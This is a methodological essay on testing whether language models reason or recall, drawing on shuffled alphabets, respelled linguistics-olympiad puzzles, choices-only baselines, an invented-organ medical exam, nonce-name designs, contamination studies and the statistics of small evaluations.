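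Webb and colleagues agree that the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a more familiar one about numbers. They compare this to how people solve a new problem by relating it to one they know. The result with code shows that GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule once it had a reliable way to look up positions, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised solved puzzles. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason directly in the new alphabet, because the code let it work with numbers instead.

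The two sides disagree about where analogy ends and a separate skill begins, and a score can't settle that. But describing the whole drop as lost memory of puzzles can be misleading, because everyone who solves a puzzle in the ordinary alphabet recalls the alphabet itself. Shuffling makes that knowledge unhelpful to people and models alike, and people seem better at replacing it by looking at the list.

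Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments shows that unfamiliar characters alone need not lower accuracy. In grids of digits with one cell missing, replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's accuracy (81% to 79%). They left out puzzles with rising or falling numbers, since the symbols have no order. But when they moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Counting places in an alphabet can't explain that drop, so the objection applies to only part of the evidence against GPT-4.

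### What a comprehension check can show

Wu and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that it can be impossible to guarantee that an altered task is no harder than the ordinary one, and the counting objection is one case of this problem. For example, addition in base 9 is arguably harder than in base 10 because the sums tend to have more digits, and addition in base 11 is arguably harder because there is one more digit to learn. The penalty for renaming that Bisharat and colleagues measured in TLA⁺ is a similar problem.

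Comparing altered versions of a task with one another can help separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 than bases 8 and 16, but programmers use 8 and 16 far more. All four models that Wu and colleagues tested added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, which suggests that familiarity affected the scores, not just difficulty.

The comprehension check deals with a narrower worry, that the model never took in the altered rule. Write g_altered(x′) and g_ordinary(x′) for the right answers to its easy question x′ under the two rules. The check works only if

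g_altered(x′) ≠ g_ordinary(x′).

To check whether a model was using base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it for the next whole number. In base 9, 10 comes after 8, so a model that answers 9 is still using base 10. Lewis and Mitchell ran a similar check for the alphabets by asking which letter comes before or after a given one. GPT-4 got at least 93% right in every condition, so it had not simply ignored the printed alphabet.

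A check that doesn't satisfy the inequality is too easy to pass. When Lewis and Mitchell moved only two letters, 147 of their 175 "next letter" questions were about pairs still in their usual places. A model that ignored the new alphabet would get all of those right, so the recall-only score is at least 84%. Lewis and Mitchell avoided this problem by reporting the moved letters separately. With two letters moved, GPT-3.5's combined score for naming the previous letter would have been a reassuring 92%, even though it was right every time for undisturbed pairs and only 49% of the time for the others.

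The puzzles themselves can have the same weakness. In one sample prompt, b and u are swapped, `a u c d` becomes `a u c e`, and the model must apply the same change to `i j k l`. The answer is `i j k m`, which is also the answer in the ordinary alphabet. Problems like this make the shuffled alphabet seem easier to follow than it is.

A well-designed check may still test only part of what the task needs. In the shuffled example, a solver has to notice that the last letter changed, work out that w is one step after k, and then take one step from r. Asking what comes after r tests only the last of these, and a model could pass by finding r in the prompt and copying the letter after it. GPT-4 scored near-perfectly on this check but only 10.8% on distances, which suggests that it could take a step much more reliably than it could identify one, though the two scores come from different versions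 of the model.

Hodel and West's check was weaker still. They gave GPT-3 the original problems with the ordinary alphabet written out in the prompt, and one-step problems with the shuffled alphabet. They treated it as able to process the changes because its accuracy was at least 30% of the original level in every case except moving a letter back in the shuffled alphabet. A model could lose 70% of its accuracy and still meet that threshold, so meeting it is little evidence that the model understands the change.

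A failed check is ambiguous too. A model that knows what follows 8 in base 10 but not in base 9 may have misread the instruction, or it may depend on base 10 in the way the experiment was designed to detect. Extra steps are also ambiguous. Wu and colleagues asked for notes from well-known melodies in unusual keys. A model that first recalls the melody in its usual key and then converts each note has more work to do, so its lower score partly reflects difficulty. But needing the extra step may itself be a sign that the model depends on the usual key. GPT-4's detour through numbers can be read either way.

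### Children and later models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, used shorter strings that even young children can handle. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four newer models on the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols:

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
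| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children, who didn't know the Greek letters, did no worse with them than with their own alphabet. Every model did worse with Greek letters and worse still with symbols. Claude 3.5 did well at naming neighbouring letters or symbols in all three lists, so a weakness in that skill alone can't explain its drop. When the researchers tested each rule separately, the models could repeat a symbol easily but often failed to step back or to move two places forward. Stevenson and colleagues link this to the models' training to predict what comes next.

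A similar imbalance appears in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models, given two worked examples, mostly solved problems that move a letter forward but did worse on problems that move one back. On the backward problems, a Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time and the unchanged final letter every time. It may have identified which letter had to change but been unable to find the new one, as the counting objection would predict, although copying an unchanged letter is weak evidence of understanding.

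Stevenson and colleagues limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room for written reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models to future work. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review of computer models of analogy, still relies on their GPT-3 to GPT-4 results for altered alphabets. These scores support the critics' claim that old models answering almost immediately were less adaptable than people, but they are a poor guide to what a 2026 reasoning model would do.

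Results from other tasks support Webb and colleagues' narrower claim that the early failures did not show a general inability to reason with unfamiliar symbols. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer planning tasks when random strings replaced the names, and o1 answered about 80% of the RCC-8 questions with swapped names. A model that reasons at length can also number the letters of a shuffled alphabet in writing, without running code. But neither task involves letter analogies, and neither result shows whether difficulty with counting caused GPT-4's failures.

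A direct test should also ask for the rule, because an unintended rule can produce a correct string. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) assessed both models' solutions to grid puzzles and the rules the models gave for them. They did this after OpenAI's o3-preview exceeded human accuracy on a related benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. With a shuffled alphabet, the stated rule would also make some errors easier to interpret. If a model answers `t n j s` and explains that it moved the last letter one step forward, it has understood the analogy but used the wrong alphabet.

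## Language puzzles with new spellings or missing clues

Shuffling the alphabet removes a familiar order, but the puzzles at linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, are unfamiliar from the start because they use real languages that hardly any contestant knows. The solver gets some words or sentences with translations, works out the rules and applies them to new examples. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) explain in *The IOL-AI Challenge* that a puzzle must be solvable without knowledge of any foreign language or of advanced linguistics.

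In 2013, for instance, the UK Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO) set a puzzle about Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts. Two of its six examples are "mahāmatto nisīdati" ("The minister sits down") and "samano tathāgato hoti" ("The philosopher is enlightened"). One question asks for "The philosopher sits down" in Pali. The subject comes first in both examples, so the answer is "samano nisīdati". Someone who had studied Pali could answer without looking at the examples.

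A language model may be in the same position. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LINGOLY-TOO* that GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, which would make a Welsh puzzle trivial for it. A model may also have seen the puzzle itself, since UKLO publishes its puzzles and solutions. Both are forms of recall, but knowing a language helps even with an unpublished puzzle.

### Respelling a language

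LINGOLY-TOO, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tries to block both kinds of recall by changing how the language is spelled. Khouja and colleagues started from 82 UKLO puzzles and turned each into a template:

1. An annotator marked all the foreign-language text by hand, replaced the language's name with "Language X" and removed cultural and geographic hints that solvers don't need.
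2. Experts wrote rules for each puzzle stating which letters could change places. Groups of letters that stand for one sound, such as "sh", counted as one unit.
3. A program randomly chose up to six respellings that followed these rules and applied each one throughout the puzzle and its answers.
4. Two team members with olympiad experience checked the annotations, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed that a sample of the respelled puzzles could still be solved by the same steps.

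This turned 1,005 questions into 6,995, counting the originals. Only exact matches score.

Here is an invented puzzle in two spellings:

| English | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| river, rivers | lanu, lanuku | kemi, kemipi |
| stone, stones | meka, mekaku | lape, lapepi |
| bird, birds | tali, taliki | seku, sekupu |
| boat, boats | rupe, rupeki | nita, nitapu |
| tree, trees | nise, ? | mura, ? |

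In the original, the plural ending is -ku after "a" or "u" and -ki after "e" or "i", so the answer is "niseki". In the respelled version, the ending is -pi after "e" or "i" and -pu after "a" or "u", so the answer is "murapu". Both versions require the same reasoning, but a speaker of the original language would not recognise "mura".

The respelling works because it exchanges "a" with "e" and "u" with "i", which keeps "e" and "i" in one group and "a" and "u" in the other. Speakers pronounce "e" and "i" with the tongue further forward, and a solver may use that as a clue. Exchanging only "a" and "i" would give -ku after "u" or "i" and -ka after "a" or "e". That rule would still be consistent but would no longer follow the sounds, so the puzzle would be harder.

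Real puzzles need the same care. In a Turkish one, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, each used after a particular pair of vowels, such as -siz after "e" or "i". A respelling can swap one pair for another but must keep each pair together. Khouja and colleagues also left unchanged the loanwords that help solvers get started. In a UKLO puzzle about Taa, for example, many contestants began by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box".

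### Scores on original and respelled puzzles

The best models' exact-match score fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the respelled ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled puzzles. Its score was 0.81 on the easiest puzzles and about 0.31 on the hardest. Written reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on respelled puzzles from 0.30 to 0.44.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each model by its worst result across the versions of each question, which lowered GPT-5's score to 0.29. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but a model whose answers vary from run to run would also do worse on its worst version than on average, even if every spelling were equally easy.

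To find out whether the models had memorised the published answers, the researchers tested four of them on five UKLO puzzles from 2025 that were not yet online:

| Model | Original | Respelled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

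All four scores dropped, although none of the models could have seen the solutions. Five puzzles are too few to compare the models with each other. But if the drops are not due to chance, they must come from knowledge of the languages or from the difficulty of the new spellings.

Knowledge of a language should matter most when a model has read a lot of it. Respelling lowered scores by an average of 59 percentage points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle, and by 57 on an Italian one. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text exists in a language, and found that scores fell more for widely spoken languages at the two highest levels of difficulty. A few respellings of puzzles about Navajo and Tadaksahak, a Saharan language, raised scores.

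This is the best evidence in the study that the models used what they knew of the languages. However, an unfamiliar spelling might itself hurt performance more in well-documented languages. The program that splits text into tokens keeps common letter sequences together, so respelling a Finnish word may break it into less useful pieces, while a word from a rare language was probably already in awkward pieces.

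Khouja and colleagues tested this explanation on Aya 23, a multilingual open model, by forcing it to read the foreign words letter by letter:

| How Aya 23 read the words | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| A dash between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 |

Reading letter by letter did not improve the respelled score, so they concluded that tokens alone don't explain the drop. The test is weak because Aya 23 could solve hardly any of the puzzles and was not trained to read single letters. With dashes, the drop from respelling shrank from 0.037 to 0.006, mostly because the original score fell. Splitting up the familiar words lowered the score about as much as respelling them, which may mean that Aya 23 could no longer use what it had learned, or that it needs familiar tokens to work with a word.

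### The trial with human solvers

People who don't know a language have no knowledge of it to lose when its spelling changes. Khouja and colleagues therefore gave each of 172 people one of six easy puzzles, half in the original spelling and half respelled. The participants spoke only English and had university degrees, and each had up to 45 minutes. The researchers reworded the instructions and changed some of the foreign words in all but one puzzle so that a quick search would not turn up the answers.

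Participants averaged 21.7% with the original spellings and 16.0% with the new ones, a drop of 5.7 points. Renaming similarly lowered language models' performance in TLA⁺. The drop in human scores is a little surprising, since shuffled alphabets had hardly affected people on the simplest letter analogies. One medallist thought the respelled languages looked less familiar, and participants spent somewhat less time on them, so some may have been discouraged.

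The size of the drop is uncertain. Adjusted for which puzzles people received, it was 5.8 points with a p-value of 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only half of the participants scored better than random guessing, which would have earned about 9% on average. English speakers may also have found some of the languages easier in their original form, such as Ligurian, which has the word "pásta".

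It is not clear whether models lose more than people do. Khouja and colleagues give two sets of average model scores for these six puzzles. In one, the average fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, a loss of 46% of the original score, compared with 26% for people. In the other, it fell from 0.45 to 0.37, a larger drop than people's in points but a smaller one as a proportion of the original score. The reasoning models alone lost about as many points as people did.

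Newer models have less trouble with unseen puzzles. Sánchez and colleagues gave 15 models the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before anyone had published them. The olympiad's jury scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5, which is above the lowest gold-medal score (70.0) and would have placed it fourth among the 255 contestants.

They also tested seven models with the languages' names and background information removed. Claude's automatic score fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 39.4 to 46.8. None of the seven changes was statistically significant. The only clear drop was on the problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. That drop probably had little to do with memory, because "Dnye" means "language" and one question used the word, so the name had been a clue. The words in the puzzles kept their spelling,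 so a model that knew them could still use that knowledge.

### Subtracting the score without clues

LINGOLY, the 2024 benchmark that LINGOLY-TOO extends, contains 1,133 questions from 90 UKLO puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). Its creators, Bean and colleagues, asked models the questions both with and without the translated sentences that serve as clues. They calculated a corrected score by subtracting the score without the clues from the score with them.

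A solver who knows nothing about Pali can't translate "The philosopher sits down" without the examples, so N should measure what the model remembers. But C − N counts only the questions that a model gets right with the clues and wrong without them, so it leaves out any answer that the model remembers but could also have worked out.

Suppose a model can infer the answers to 40 of 100 questions from the clues and knows 20 answers already. The corrected score depends on how many questions are in both groups:

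| Known answers that it could also infer | C | N | C − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 8, as expected by chance | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| all 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The correct figure for inference is 40 in every row, but the subtraction removes half of it in the last row. Some overlap is likely, because the answers to short, simple questions tend to be easier both to infer and to remember.

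The subtraction can also remove too little. The translated sentences may lead a model to recall a language or published solution that it would not have recalled from the question alone, and the extra correct answers then look like inference. A model that refuses to answer without clues gets an N of zero however much it has memorized, so nothing is subtracted.

Models differ a good deal in this kind of caution. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) told three models to answer "N/A" when a puzzle did not contain enough information. They removed one translated example at a time from 53 UKLO puzzles to make 106 altered puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no answer on 30 of these, Gemini 3 Flash on six and GPT-5.4 on two. Most of Gemini's abstentions and both of GPT-5.4's were on puzzles that the same model had also left unanswered in their original version.

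Removing one example disturbs a puzzle less than removing everything. Majmudar and Filatova looked for examples containing a word that appears in no other example but is needed for a question, and found at least one in 46 of the 53 puzzles. After they removed the most important example from each puzzle, Gemini's average score fell only from 0.73 to 0.66. On 21 puzzles, it scored at least as well on an altered version it had labeled unsolvable as on the original, and on a Cherokee puzzle its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

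Majmudar and Filatova suggest recall as a possible explanation, but inference from the remaining text is another. In the Pali puzzle, only one example contains "hoti" ("is"), and they count two questions as unanswerable without that example. One of them asks for the meaning of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti". The puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god", and another example shows that the ending -assa means "of". A solver who knows no Pali can guess that the sentence means "The king is the god of the village", and then use "hoti" to answer the other question, which asks for a Pali sentence with "is".

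The improvement on the Cherokee puzzle is also poor evidence of recall, because removing an example shouldn't improve a model's recall. Each model attempted each version only once, so chance may explain the improvement.

### Right answers without the question

Scores on respelled puzzles show how much of N can be guesswork. Without the translated sentences, GPT-4o got 8% of the original questions right and 2% of the respelled ones, while Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. Knowledge of the language can't help much with a respelled question, so the correct answers there were probably mostly guesses. Llama got 11% of the respelled questions right when the answer was a digit, and 49% when it was yes or no. GPT-4o's extra correct answers on the originals look more like real knowledge. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

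Researchers had met this problem before, in a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues trained models on the hypotheses alone, a test known as a hypothesis-only baseline. Such models can do well by exploiting patterns in the wording, even if they have never seen the test questions. For example, if the people who wrote the sentences often made contradictions by adding "not", a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that word.

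Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice tests by showing models the answer choices without the question. They tried four language models on three popular tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 got 58.5% right, 33 points above that baseline.

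One test for memorised answers kept the question but made the four choices identical or blank. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then do well, and none beat chance by more than a small margin. A model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter would also fail, so the test doesn't rule out every kind of memory.

Some models seemed to work out the missing question. In one experiment, Llama 2 first guessed the question from the answer choices and then answered that question. Among 43 cases in which it chose the right answer and had written a question that one of the choices could answer, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original.

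Reasoning models let researchers look at these strategies more closely. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models, all of which scored well above chance from the choices alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. In 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models, the researchers found several approaches:

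- recalling facts about the choices
- ruling out false statements, such as one about spiders eating grass
- looking for what the choices have in common
- guessing the missing question
- picking an answer for a superficial reason, such as a number that looks "messy"

When a model tried to guess the missing question before choosing an answer, its guess matched the meaning of the original in 83% of the cases where it chose correctly and 9% of those where it chose incorrectly. The researchers therefore argue that success without the question is not always a sign of a flaw in the test or the model. The written reasoning passed their checks for consistency, but it may not reflect what determined the answer.

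Other successes do point to a badly written question. Given only the choices of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The missing question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has the model pick an answer and guess the missing question, then checks how close the guess is to the original.

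### An exam about an invented organ

The models in these tests had still learned a lot about spiders and refrigerators in training. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, wanted an exam on a subject no model could have learned about, so they invented an organ called the Glianorex. A doctor wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook and then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it, 488 in total. There is also a French version of the questions.

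The models answered the exam questions without access to either textbook and averaged 63.8%. Two doctors who each answered 100 of the questions got 27% right, about what guessing would give. In a separate analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the answer choices.

DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning shows how it arrived at some of its answers. It preferred specific answers to vague ones because exam writers tend to make the right answer more detailed. It assumed that diseases of the Glianorex would resemble real autoimmune diseases. It sometimes made up facts about the organ, which usually led to a wrong answer but occasionally to a right one.

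Models can't answer the exam's questions from knowledge of the organ, but they could still use what they know about medicine and exams. They may also have had an advantage because other models wrote the questions, and the answers one model rates as likely may resemble those another would write. Griot and colleagues doubt that such biases explain the gap, partly because the doctors scored so low. But doctors don't share a language model's writing habits, so their scores can't rule out that explanation.

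Subtracting one score from the other, as LINGOLY does, would give DeepSeek-V3 a corrected score of 23.6%. This would count the 46.5% as memory, even though there was no real organ to remember. The 23.6% also would not measure how well the model reasons from supplied facts, because the full questions came without the textbook.

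## Combining the controls in one evaluation

No version of the Glianorex exam included the textbook, so the results can't show what the models would have learned from it. Other studies have similar gaps because they use one or two controls at a time. Cohn and Blackwell, for instance, tested o1 on RCC-8 without definitions and with nonce names, but not with both changes together. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's training data can fill such gaps by testing each kind of name both with and without definitions.

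### Six conditions from five prompts

| Names | With definitions | Without definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The ordinary score, to which recall and reasoning can both contribute | What the model can do from memory |
| Nonce | What it can do without familiar names, by reasoning or by recognising the task | The guessing floor |
| Swapped | Whether it follows definitions that conflict with the usual ones | The model's own recall-only score |

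The last condition uses the same prompt as the usual names, because without definitions the prompt doesn't indicate that the names have been swapped. The evaluator only has to regrade the same answers with the answer key for the swap. In QSTRBench, a model with perfect memory would get 10 of the 80 RCC-8 questions right under the swap. A real model's memory has gaps, so its score may differ from 10, and regrading measures the difference.

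The guessing floor also has to be measured, because formulas can underestimate it. Cohn and Blackwell's guess rates imply a score of about 1.6% on the 80 questions. But a count over the published table shows that a program that always repeated the first relation in the question would get 18 right (four converses and 14 compositions), or 22.5%. The prompt for measuring the floor should list the eight nonce words and require an answer, since a model that declines to guess would score zero.

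The prompts should differ only in their names and definitions, so all five should leave out the calculus's name. Each prompt with definitions also needs a comprehension check.

These invented scores show how the conditions work together for four models with the same ordinary score:

| Model | Usual, defined | Usual, undefined | Nonce, defined | Nonce, undefined | Swapped, defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
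| A | 90% | 10% | 88% | 8% | 87% |
| B | 90% | 86% | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| C | 90% | 86% | 88% | 8% | 87% |
| D | 90% | 10% | 60% | 8% | 62% |

Model A needs the definitions and can use them with any names. Model B answers from memory and fails when it can't rely on the names. Model C can use either the definitions or its memory, as o1 apparently can on RCC-8, so we can't tell from its scores which it used in the ordinary version.

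Model D loses 30 points with nonce names, probably mostly because the names are unfamiliar. It can solve almost nothing without the definitions, so it had little memorized knowledge to use. An evaluator who ran only the original and nonce-name versions might attribute the loss to memory. That could still be the right explanation if the definitions trigger recall of a calculus that the names alone don't.

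### Choosing names and structures

An evaluation needs several sets of nonce words, because the choice of words can change the score greatly, as it did for QwQ-32B on Blocksworld. An evaluator could generate ten sets, shuffle which word stands for which relation in each, and report how much the score varies between sets.

The new names should also take about as many tokens as the old ones. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, DC, EC, PO and EQ are one token each and NTPP is three. Matching the number of letters doesn't achieve this, as Bisharat and colleagues found in TLA⁺. Tokenizers differ, so evaluators have to check the counts for each model. A one-token replacement for DC may be hard to find, since most single tokens are common words or word pieces that already have associations. It may be easier to compare the nonce words with longer familiar names, such as "externally connected".

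A model can remember more about famous structures, so the evaluation also needs obscure or invented ones. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that they favoured well-known calculi and that obscure ones might test reasoning better. Their RCC-22 questions partly address this, because nobody had published that calculus's conceptual neighbourhoods before. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort got 78% of the RCC-22 questions right, compared with 98% for INDU, a calculus of time intervals and their durations. But this gap is weak evidence about the role of memory, because RCC-22 may be harder and INDU is the less cited of the two.

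An invented structure can be simple. Suppose seven places are arranged in a circle, and call two places "same", "next", "near" or "far" if they are zero, one, two or three steps apart by the shorter way round. If x is next to y and y is far from z, then x is near z or far from z. With eight places, x would be two or four steps from z. A program can work out these answers by trying every arrangement, and changing the number of places produces a new set of answers.

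The model has no published answers about this table to recall, so if its score drops when nonce words replace "next" and "near", the drop estimates the effect of renaming alone. Subtracting it from the drop on RCC-8 gives a rough estimate of how much of the RCC-8 drop is due to memory, much as Bisharat and colleagues subtracted the drop on unseen tasks. The subtraction assumes that good names help equally in both structures, which may not be true.

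### Altered and freshly generated questions

It would be cheaper to alter an existing benchmark than to invent a structure. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing so on ten models and five benchmarks. They first checked that the models showed no sign of having seen the questions, then fine-tuned a copy of each model on them. Two measures show how well each alteration worked:

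- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model's result (right or wrong) is the same before and after the alteration.
- Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the clean model and the fine-tuned copy have the same result.

Comparing results question by question can reveal differences that equal totals hide. If a model gets only questions 1 and 2 of five right in the original and only questions 4 and 5 in the altered version, its accuracy is 40% both times, but its fidelity is 0.2.

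These are average results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after a single pass of fine-tuning with the questions mixed into other data:

| Version | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six alterations combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about how the concepts relate | 0.666 | 0.970 |

None of the 16 alterations meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than the original on all five benchmarks. The four methods that wrote new questions were more resistant on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but their fidelity was low. Heavy rewording also caused mistakes. One method changed "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

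None of the 20 methods used nonce names with supplied definitions, so the study doesn't show how well that control resists contamination. But the results are a reason not to assume that new wording makes a question new to a model.

Keeping questions private is safer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on 89 coding tasks and 62.5% on modified versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The modified tasks may have been harder, but the study also reports more direct evidence of leakage. Some base models, which have had only the initial training on general text, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt.

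New questions of a familiar type give less protection than one might expect, because the training data may already contain the same underlying problems in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for these "semantic duplicates" and found them for every problem in MBPP, a coding benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found across two benchmarks.

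They then fine-tuned three models on data that included duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a rate they considered realistic. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than copies trained without the duplicates. In a separate experiment, duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped. Still, the MuSR result suggests that an evaluator should keep the program that generates the questions private too, or change the structure as well as the questions.

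A test for memorisation needs a baseline for how often models succeed on questions they haven't memorised. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could supply a missing part of a question. Three recent models succeeded less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The paper suggests that patterns in some of the new questions still helped the models guess, so completing an old question correctly doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

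### The precision of one score

If a model answers n independent questions with accuracy p, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 80 questions and an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.045. On RCC-8, o1 scored 0.81 without definitions and 0.80 with swapped names. That difference is less than one question, which is too small to measure reliably with this test.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from 71% to 89%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 70% to 87%. The choice matters more for perfect scores. If a model gets all fifteen Point Algebra questions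 right, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

o1 answered each RCC-8 question three times, but 240 answers are not 240 independent questions. If it always gives the same answer to a question, asking again adds nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation:

SE² = (V + W/K)/n.

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, W measures how much its results vary on the same question, and K is the number of runs per question. More runs reduce only W/K. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Three runs then give a standard error a quarter lower than one run does, and no number of runs can lower it by more than 42%.

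Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked a narrower question: what range of scores should we expect if someone repeats the same test? With r runs now and r runs later, their 95% prediction interval is the mean score plus or minus

t × s × √(2/r),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from a standard statistical table. Suppose three runs get 63, 64 and 65 of 80 questions right. Then s is 1.25 points, t is 4.30, and the interval is 80% plus or minus 4.4 points. In their own tests on compass directions, three runs were usually enough to make the interval no more than one point wide, if the evaluator set the model's randomness ("temperature") to zero and fixed its random seed.

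Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Lowering it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. For a crossed design, several runs at normal settings seem safer, provided every condition uses the same settings and service. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.833 through Microsoft's service and 0.840 through OpenAI's, a small but statistically significant difference over 90 runs.

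The choice between the prediction interval and the standard error depends on the claim. The 80 questions cover every converse, neighbourhood and composition in RCC-8, so for a claim about RCC-8 alone, only the variation between runs matters. For a claim about spatial reasoning in general, the questions are a sample, and they provide less information than 80 independent questions would. Any chain of relations can be read backwards, so the answer to a composition question also determines the answer to its mirror image. Some compositions are their own mirror images and the rest form pairs, so only 36 of the 64 are logically distinct. An analysis should treat each mirror-image pair as one group.

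### Comparing versions question by question

Comparing two versions of the same question is more precise than comparing two separate scores. Some questions are hard under any names, and that difficulty cancels out. Suppose a model's results on 100 questions are:

| | Right with nonce names | Wrong with nonce names |
|---|---|---|
| Right with usual names | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong with usual names | 5 | 15 |

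Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the result changes on 15% of the questions. If q is the share that changes, d is the drop and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the drop is √((q − d²)/n). For 80 questions, it is 4.3 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give 6.6 points.

On 80 questions, the same proportions mean that eight results get worse and four get better. McNemar's test, which is included in the software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci*, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. Here that probability is 39%, so the result is no evidence of a drop.

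To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.05²)/0.05² ≈ 460 questions.

Without pairing, each version would need about 1,090 questions. With 80 paired questions, the smallest drop the evaluator could detect this reliably is about 12 points. RCC-8 alone is therefore too small, but a generator or the 1,602 compositions in QSTRBench could supply enough.

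Repeated runs become more useful once the questions are paired, because much of the remaining variation may come from the model's inconsistency between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems. With one run per model and no pairing, the test can establish only differences of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

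To measure how inconsistent a model is, the evaluator can run the ordinary version twice and compare the two runs in the same way as the ordinary and renamed versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind. If 10% of the results change when the prompts are identical, most of the 15% in the example is noise.

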